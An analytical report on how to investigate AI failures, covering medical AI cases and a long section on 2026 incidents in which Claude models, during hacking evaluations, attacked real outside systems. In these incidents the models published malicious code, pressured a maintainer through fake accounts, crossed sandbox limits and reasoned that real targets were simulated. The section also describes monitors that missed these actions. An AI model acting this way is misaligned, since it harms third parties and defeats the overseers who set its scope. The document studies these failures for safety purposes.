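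To estimate how often this would lead to a collision, Waymo could keep its own software in the simulation and vary the scene, for example by having the child appear half a second earlier or later, from behind a different car, or on streets near many schools. Engineers would then weight each version by how often it occurs in the fleet's driving, and allow for the usual limits of simulators. Waymo's public statement gives one impact speed for one scene. It omits how many times its cars pass a school at drop-off time, how fast they usually go, and how often a child has run out and the car has stopped in time.

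## Medical AI cases

Medical AI includes programs that read X-rays, models that predict which patients will get worse, chatbots, and software that guides surgeons. Hospitals store most of their images, so an investigator can run a misread X-ray through the program again years later. But a patient's conversation with a chatbot may be lost, and nobody can repeat an operation.

### A poisoning without a chat log

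A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They never saw the conversation, and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

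The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The doctors couldn't replay the patient's conversation because they had neither his wording nor his earlier messages, so they asked a new question on the same subject. The result is still useful evidence, because if ChatGPT mentioned bromide in only one of a thousand such replies, they would have been very unlikely to see it on one try. But they don't say how many times they asked, and even one such reply in a single try is consistent with any rate above 2.5%.

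The definition of the failure matters more. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so naming it may be a correct answer to a chemistry question. Telling someone to eat it would be a much worse failure, and the doctors' question, as they report it, did not mention food. An investigator could ask the question 100 times each with a dietary purpose, a cleaning purpose and no stated purpose, then count the replies that recommend eating bromide. The test would need the old versions of ChatGPT, because an OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

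So the doctors' test shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could suggest bromide without a proper warning. It can't show what the patient read.

### "Basilar ganglia"

In 2024, Google published an example in which Med-Gemini, its family of medical models, found signs of an old stroke that a radiologist had missed on a head scan. The model placed the damage in the "left basilar ganglia", which does not exist. The basal ganglia are a part of the brain that helps control movement, while the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem.

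According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), a neurologist pointed out the error, and Google employees called it a typo. Google corrected its blog post without saying so, then restored the original wording after the neurologist complained publicly. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) now captions the example with the explanation that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data.

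The caption describes a systematic defect, although the word "typo" suggests a one-off failure. A model that learned the wrong word from its training data will probably write it again. If the model only gets the name wrong, its reports still identify the right part of the brain, and a simple text filter could correct them. If it confuses the two parts of the brain, some reports will describe damage in the wrong one. Google could find out which fault the model has by running it on a few hundred stored scans with known damage and checking both the word and the location.

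Outsiders found a different weakness in MedGemma, a newer Google model. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, showed it an X-ray of a patient's ribs, gave the patient's age and sex, and asked what it saw. It identified the problem. When she showed it the same image with only the question "What do you see in the X-ray?", it described a normal chest. On another X-ray, it correctly found gas under the diaphragm, but slightly different wording produced several false diagnoses.

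These tests did not involve Med-Gemini or the word "basilar", so they can't explain the original error. They also don't fully isolate the effect of wording. The Verge describes one answer to each question, so some of the difference may be random, and the shorter rib question left out the patient's age and sex. Twenty answers to each wording, with the same patient details in both, would separate the effect of wording from chance and from the missing details.

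Google's paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. If none of them noticed the wrong word, hospital staff would probably often miss it too, so a lack of further reports would be weak evidence that the model rarely makes the mistake.

### From ten errors to a subgroup

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They used 400 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of them with fractures. The model's AUROC was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm.

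A radiologist then looked through the ten errors for common features and noticed that abnormal bones appeared unusually often. The team checked all 400 images and found six that showed Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severe deformity at the top of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on half of those six, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

The model got three of the six images wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of 12% to 88%. If the ten errors had been spread at random over the 400 images, three or more would have been among these six about once in 4,600 times. This figure exaggerates the evidence, because the radiologist found the group by looking at the errors. Ten new X-rays of abnormal bones would be a fairer test. The model would get at least two of them wrong 99% of the time if its error rate on such images were 50%, but only about 2.5% of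 the time if it were the model's average rate.

One of the ten errors fitted no group. The model missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find obvious. Radiologists look for a smooth curve along the inner edge of the bone, called Shenton's line, and heat maps suggested that the model relied on this area too. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. The researchers thought this might have led the model to classify the hip as intact, but wrote that "little can be determined from this single error". An investigator could test the idea by collecting displaced fractures with and without such a curve. A standard subgroup table would not have prompted this test, since the model's AUROC on severely displaced fractures was 1.000.

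The largest failure appeared when the team tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford. It still ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 0.980, but it missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Many fractures at Stanford scored below the threshold of 0.62 that had worked in Adelaide. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity (the share of fractures detected) from 75% to 97%, but the model then gave false alarms on 12% of the hips without fractures. A doctor who studied one missed fracture from Stanford might never have found this cause, because nothing about the image itself was unusual.

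Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a general procedure and used the hip study as their example. They distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is their term for a systematic defect. The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping:** define what the system is for and what good it should do.
2. **Mapping:** list the ways it could fail, and rank them by severity and frequency.
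3. **Collection:** gather the model, its test data and the results of earlier tests.
4. **Testing:** look for patterns in known errors, compare groups of patients and types of case, and alter inputs to provoke failures.
5. **Reflection:** decide whether to retrain the model, change its threshold, restrict its use or withdraw it.

Most of the testing needs only the ability to submit new cases, so a hospital can do it without the developer's code.

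### Newer audits

In the hip study, a person had to notice what the errors had in common. Researchers have since tried to automate this step with slice discovery, which groups similar images. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applied it to medical images, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) extended that work.

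Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. When they sorted the images by recorded facts such as sex, age or race, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Across 15 groups that the computer found, it ranged from 61% to 92%. Four of those groups show how much the errors differ:

| Group | What the images share | Enlarged hearts detected | Normal hearts correctly cleared |
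|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 47% | 94% |
| A0 | men with a high body mass index | 10% | 95% |
| A14 | support devices such as tubes, otherwise unknown | 15% | 98% |
| A10 | pacemakers, high scores from the model | 77% | 76% |
| A5 | high scores from the model | 98% | 2% |

Group A5 has the lowest accuracy but is the least useful to an investigator, because the computer used the model's own predictions to form the groups. Any group made up mostly of positive predictions will contain few missed cases and many false alarms. Group A0 is more informative. If the incident was a missed enlarged heart in a man with a high body mass index, the model probably misses most other enlarged hearts in such men. But a single miss is not unusual, because the model misses about half of all enlarged hearts.

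An audit that finds no subgroup on which the model performs poorly can also mislead. *KAISEN* (2026) lists three explanations for such a result: there is no difference between groups, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. With only six images of abnormal bones, a model with a 20% error rate on such images would make no errors about a quarter of the time. Larger samples of rare conditions are hard to collect. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied children with brittle bone disease and found only 48 patients in 13 months of records. Those patients had 336 images, but several images of one child aren't independent cases.

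The obvious explanation for a subgroup's errors may be wrong. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of breast X-rays, found that a model missed more abnormalities where the tissue looked pulled out of shape, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Dense tissue was not significantly linked to misses, although it did affect false alarms. Someone who blamed a missed cancer on dense tissue would probably have looked for the wrong defect.

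*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* describes five false alarms in a 2026 test. Several were on growth plates, the normal gaps in a child's growing bones. Growth plates alone can't have caused these errors, or the model would have raised an alarm on nearly every child. An investigator would still need to find out how those few images differed from the rest.

### Shortcuts in X-ray models

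A model can also give the right diagnosis for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it learns to rely on a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Liu and colleagues mention skin cancer models that may respond to a surgeon's ink marks. They count a correct answer reached this way as an error because it makes future errors likely.

Suppose 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 1% of those from another do. If each hospital supplies half the images, a model that recognises only which hospital an image came from will reach an AUROC of 0.78, even though it can't distinguish X-rays with pneumonia from those without it within either hospital.

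*Toward universal representations of the living* recounts how Zech and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2018. Their pneumonia models performed inconsistently across hospitals, and a network could identify the hospital system a chest X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy. Based on this finding, the paper recommends an internal test that involves freezing the diagnostic model and training a second model to predict the hospital or scanner from the first one's activations. As with any probe, success would not show that the diagnostic model uses this information for the diagnosis.

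A carefully balanced set of test images can show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues tried this with hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). From an image, they could predict the scanner model perfectly and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Their fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. When they chose test images so that people with and without fractures had similar patient traits and hospital factors, it fell to 0.52, which is little better than guessing. This drop is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the ability to recognise a scanner.

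After a model misreads a single chest X-ray, an investigator could cover the hospital marker on the image and run it again. They should also try covering a patch of the same size elsewhere instead, since any blank patch might change the model's output. If the diagnosis changes only when the marker is covered, the model is using the marker, and the next step is to repeat the test on many images.

Newer work confirms that chest X-ray models perform differently depending on how staff took the image and what devices it shows, but it less often proves that a shortcut is the cause. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, these factors had the strongest links with the groups that the computer found. The model detected 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam passed from back to front, but 46% when it passed from front to back. The second method makes every heart look larger, so those images may be harder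 to judge. Pacemakers may raise the model's score because the model uses them as a shortcut, or because people who have them more often have enlarged hearts. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* likewise notes that differences between groups of patients can come from the labels, the threshold, the hospital or several causes at once.

### A sepsis model in use

Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, while the company's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. At a commonly used alert threshold, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

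At this hospital, the model missed patients more often than it caught them, though anyone who investigated only one of those misses might have called it an exception. Wong and colleagues found this by counting every stay, including those in which nothing went wrong. Their result applies to one hospital system and one version of the model, so another hospital would have to repeat the count on its own records.

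A model can also get worse without any change in its AUROC. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI in use, found systems whose predicted risks had become inaccurate even though they still ranked patients well. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk reaches 10%, and the predictions drift down to half the true risk. The order of the patients stays the same, but someone with a true risk of 15% now scores 7.5% and triggers no alert. Each missed alert may look like a separate accident, although the same shift in the scores caused them all. In the same study, it typically took 3 to 14 days to confirm whether patients had sepsis, which delays any attempt to spot the pattern.

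### Injury reports without a denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Reuters counted at least 1,401 such reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Only 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. A device that uses AI can also fail because of a battery or a cable, so the total is a poor measure of AI failures. The count of 115 may be too low, because doctors can't report that software missed a disease if they never find out.

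The reports also lack a denominator, the number of times people used each device. Reuters' account of the TruDi Navigation System, which tracks surgeons' instruments during sinus operations, shows why this matters. In 2021 Acclarent, a distributor of the system, announced that TruDi's software would now use machine learning. Over about three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over roughly four years afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured.

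That is about nine times as many reports per year, a rise far too large to be chance. But if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation did not change, and if they used it twice as often, that number rose more than fourfold. Several reports can also describe the same incident, and publicity can make people report more. The counts justify an investigation, but they can't show that machine learning made the device less safe.

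Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies this and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the device is not the only factor the two cases share.

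Even if a surgeon's instrument was in the wrong place, the fault could lie in several parts of the procedure. The machine-learning feature identifies anatomy and calculates a path, whereas TruDi was already on the market as a navigation system before it had that feature. If the hospital and the company kept detailed records, an investigator could look for evidence like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
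|---|---|
| The machine-learning feature marked the anatomy or path wrongly | The saved scan produces the same mistake again, but not with the feature switched off |
| The system lost track of the instrument | The recorded position differs from the site of the injury, although staff had aligned the scan correctly |
| Staff aligned the scan badly with the patient's head | Known landmarks on the head and the scan do not match |
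| The surgeon went off course | The recorded position was correct and matches the site of the injury |

An injury can have more than one cause. If a surgeon notices a small error in the display on most days but misses it once and a patient is hurt, the software has a systematic defect even though the injury also depended on the surgeon.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other reports came from data display problems. It had also blamed "user confusion" for some incidents. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its classification.

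Recalls are somewhat better evidence of lasting defects, because a company usually recalls a device for a problem that affects more than one patient. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for comparable devices. But an AI device can be recalled for a fault that has nothing to do with AI, so an investigator has to read the stated cause.

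### Replaying images, but not patients

Once doctors have acted on a prediction, nobody can see what would have happened to the patient without it. If a sepsis alert leads to antibiotics and the patient stays well, it is unclear whether the antibiotics prevented sepsis or the alert was wrong. The same ambiguity arose with the HIV predictions that led to preventive drugs.

A stored image doesn't change, so an investigator can run it through the original model, a newer version or a competitor. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, published in 2026, did this with 3,902 head scans. Two radiologists and three programs looked for bleeding. They all agreed that 3,517 scans showed none, and experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed bleeding in 176. The programs found 24 cases that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist caught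 16 of those. This comparison separates the software's errors from the doctors', but it can't reveal a bleed that both radiologists and all three programs missed, because the experts didn't review the scans on which they all agreed.

The image alone may not be enough to reproduce an incident. *State of the AI* describes a hospital system in which software reads the technical information attached to each image and decides which AI programs should run on it. If that software failed to send a scan to the diagnostic model, the model may work correctly in a replay even though it never received the scan during the incident. For medical images, the attached information and the routing log therefore need to be saved too.

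Replaying the image also leaves out the doctor who saw the result. Researchers can study how AI advice affects doctors by showing many of them the same written cases with and without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians, who made the right diagnosis 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. After an incident, an investigator could show the misread scan, mixed in with others, to a large group of radiologists and give a random half of them the model's wrong answer. If that half missed the disease much more often than the other half, the model's error probably contributed to the original misdiagnosis.

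## Language model agent cases

The log of a language model agent records nearly everything the model read, wrote and did, so investigators can restart a failed run from almost any step. In 2026, Anthropic did this for incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It published its first explanation in July and withdrew part of it six weeks later, after rerunning the logs, editing them, examining the models' activations and recreating the tests.

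### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a secret piece of data, the flag, on a target machine. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not list any systems as off limits. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products were off.

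| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task but couldn't, then entered an outsider's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
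| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

### The July explanation and the September one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers every incident except the one with Opus 4.6, which nobody had found yet. It describes them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this view, the models did their task and mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, so closing the internet connection would prevent a recurrence. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation.

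Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) still gives the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but also attributes the incidents to two lasting faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The company added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

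Both explanations describe a systematic defect, but in different places. If the defect was only in the test network, repairing the network removes it. If it was also in the models, the open connection was just a trigger condition, and the models could fail again wherever there is a similar connection.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues for something close to the July view. It describes a problem with the supply of tests, not "four independent model failures", because one partner built all four tests. Because of that shared partner, the incidents are not four independent pieces of evidence about Claude. But a fifth incident, in July 2026, involved a different tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's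 incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

### What the record searches found

A low failure rate across many test runs does not show that a failure was a one-off. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%, with a 95% range of 10% to 36%.

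Different exposure to the trigger conditions probably explains much of the difference. AISI's 43 runs all used Mythos 5 with a working connection, while the 141,006 runs included other models, and many presumably had a closed connection. AISI also counted more than break-ins as failures. To learn how Claude behaves under the trigger conditions, an investigator would need the number of runs that had an open connection and a task the model could not finish inside the exercise.

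In July, the company used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further incidents as severe as the first four.

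Claude's review may come back clean only because Claude accepted another Claude model's excuses. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident had this weakness. Anthropic found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, but it could have missed others for the same reason. An investigator can guard against this by running the search both with and without the model's reasoning.

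The automatic checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects this is because the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise. The filters that block hacking requests in released models would have stopped all three models, because these filters react to the exercise's instructions before any attack begins.

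### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the behaviour of the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved. The model had recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack without being prompted. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

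Researchers resampled that decision by restarting the model from the moment it had recognised the company and letting it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the good outcome in July was mostly luck.

The model might have stopped eventually despite the 5.5% figure. If it had a new 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If its later decisions mostly followed its earlier ones, it could instead go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and longer reruns would help to find out.

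The researchers also changed what the model saw or wrote at that point:

| Change | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Real company details replaced with obviously fake ones | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral statement is the control for the last two rows, so the 100% should be compared with 14%. The effect is still very large. Signs that the company was real therefore did influence the decision to stop, but they were rarely enough to cause it.

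Another change points to a possible trigger for the attacks. When the researchers gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, in every rerun it used the command within four turns of losing its target. In the original incident, the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped it. Both models attacked outsiders after their own target had disappeared and they had no working way to quit.

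### Signs of reality and signs of permission

Opus 4.7 had written during its run that the company's website was real. Its error seemed to be about permission, since it treated the site as part of the exercise because it could reach it and the names matched. The researchers tested this by changing one factor at a time:

| Added to the log | Acted against the real company | Did more than read pages or data |
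|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

This is some of the clearest evidence in the investigation, because the first row is a proper control and the two kinds of sign had very different effects. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row. If so, a fall from 69% to 23% would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The small difference between the first two rows is less informative, because with so few reruns the registration record could have raised or lowered the true rate by up to about 20 percentage points. No failures in 48 reruns would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%.

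The model's answers to questions fit the same explanation. When the researchers paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none. In reruns without these questions, it brought up permission only 1.5% of the time.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet made it more likely to write that the target might be real, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

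A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who adds an instruction just before the failure may therefore greatly overestimate how well it would work at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions.

All these reruns start from a history that already contains the model's own choices, so some of the failures may come from the model following that history. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results and could not check every classification by hand. It trusts comparisons more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict on both sides of the comparison.

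### Was the reasoning biased?

To test whether Mythos 5 had misread the evidence, the researchers showed each result from its log to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model in the original run had clearly done so for only about 1%. For the research model, while it was debating the question, the figures were 66% and 31%.

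The gap for Mythos 5 exaggerates the bias. Nobody had asked the original model the question, and it took no position on 27% of the results. The fresh copies also lacked the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A sensible person told this would also have thought more of the results were simulated. The experiment shows that context changed how the model read the evidence, but not how much of the change was unreasonable.

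Other results are harder to excuse. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it admitted a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. By the time it published the software, that share had fallen close to zero, even though there was more evidence that the internet was real. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

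### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to compare Mythos 5's activations with its words. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched controls. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated.

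Anthropic judged these results inconclusive on their own. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small, and many positions from one transcript are not independent evidence. In 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers, the autoencoders' descriptions included something like "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions may reveal a hidden motive or only summarise the text, since the model was writing a justification.

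A control for the research model was probably too small to settle this. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but then continued with its task in 210 of those 225. The descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no such sign in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the other 15 responses, a sign that appears in 1 in 21 responses would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

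The internal readings agree with the other evidence of bias, but the case for a lasting fault would be almost as strong without them.

### Recreating the tests

Reruns of an old log can't show how often a model would get into the same situation by itself. Anthropic therefore used an automated auditor, a language model that simulates the tested model's surroundings, to build new exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

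AISI built a similar test with 100 scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Four Claude models took both tests:

| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
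| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's 82% comes from 150 runs, so the 95% range is about 75% to 88%. Mythos 5 failed far more often than the other models in both tests, which is good evidence that its behaviour in the incidents was not a rare fluke. The failure rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, differ between the tests by a factor of 30 or more, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action as failures.

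Neither column measures how often models behave badly in real use, because Anthropic's auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users give Claude impossible tasks with unclear limits. A low score also doesn't show that a model is safe. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.7 scored 22% and Opus 4.6 scored 21%, both below the newer models' scores, yet Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. The newer models improve on Mythos 5, but this test does not show that they improve on the models before Mythos 5.

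Reruns of the original logs also gave mixed results for Opus 5. It always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. An investigator with only one of those logs would have wrongly predicted how Opus 5 would behave in the other.

In every recreated run with severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. For the newer models, the recreated attacks are therefore weaker evidence of what they would do to a real target. Mythos 5 had written the same thing during the real incident, when it was wrong, so its judgment about what is fake is not a reliable safeguard against attacks on real systems.

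Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of transcripts that someone might be testing its conduct, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether those models had become safer or better at recognising the test. The measured failure rate can therefore be too high if a model realises it is in a simulation, or too low if it realises it is being judged.

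The failures also occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic set ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. At least where an agent's task turns out to be impossible, these results are a reason for caution about Anthropic's belief that the faults behind the incidents are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything.

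### The Hugging Face recreation

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of parts of that attack and made the technical steps easy, so the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

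Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a copy of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. This copy carried out the attack in 38% of runs. It serves as a positive control, showing that the simulation can produce the failure and that the other models' clean results are not just due to a broken test. The error range around the 38% is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model had as many runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

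The failed recreation suggests a possible cause of OpenAI's incident, because the same model attacked or didn't depending on whether it had learned to cheat in training. It does not show that the incident was a one-off, since it used different models in a simpler setting. Measuring how often OpenAI's own models fail in the original setting would require rerunning them from the original logs.

### Looking for a cause in training

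If Anthropic could find what in Mythos 5's training caused the biased reasoning, it could remove the cause and see whether the fault went away. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another copy that had branched off from the same point in training and was trained on more alignment environments, which include tasks that reward a model for accepting that something is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the other copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1.

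This is an experiment on the model itself, so it is better evidence about causes than any log. However, each average comes from 60 runs across only 12 scenarios, and a language model assigned the scores. Anthropic had also trained the released version to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which could account for part of the difference if the other copy did not have that training.

Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with some of these environments, then dropped them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake, but it found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on, so training did not seem to reward them directly.

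Biased reasoning alone also can't easily explain why Mythos 5 did so much more harm than other models. Opus 4.6 scored worse on the bias scale but caused severe harm in only 21% of the recreated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios, but it suggests that something else, such as greater recklessness or skill, made the bias more dangerous in Mythos 5.

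### Outside checks

Anthropic was investigating its own products and decided which experiments to run and publish. Some of what it published went against its interests, including the reversal of its July explanation and the admission about training. It also released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, but outsiders can't rerun the internal research model or inspect the training data.

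METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from this inquiry.

Limits on what METR can publish may matter as much as limits on what it can see. In a separate review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. Nothing was redacted from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to block its publication.

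The Hugging Face incident shows what a second investigation can add. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined it separately from OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered, and found the outside report far more revealing.

The closest thing to an outside check for Claude so far is AISI's work on its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in all 25 reruns, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still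 continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

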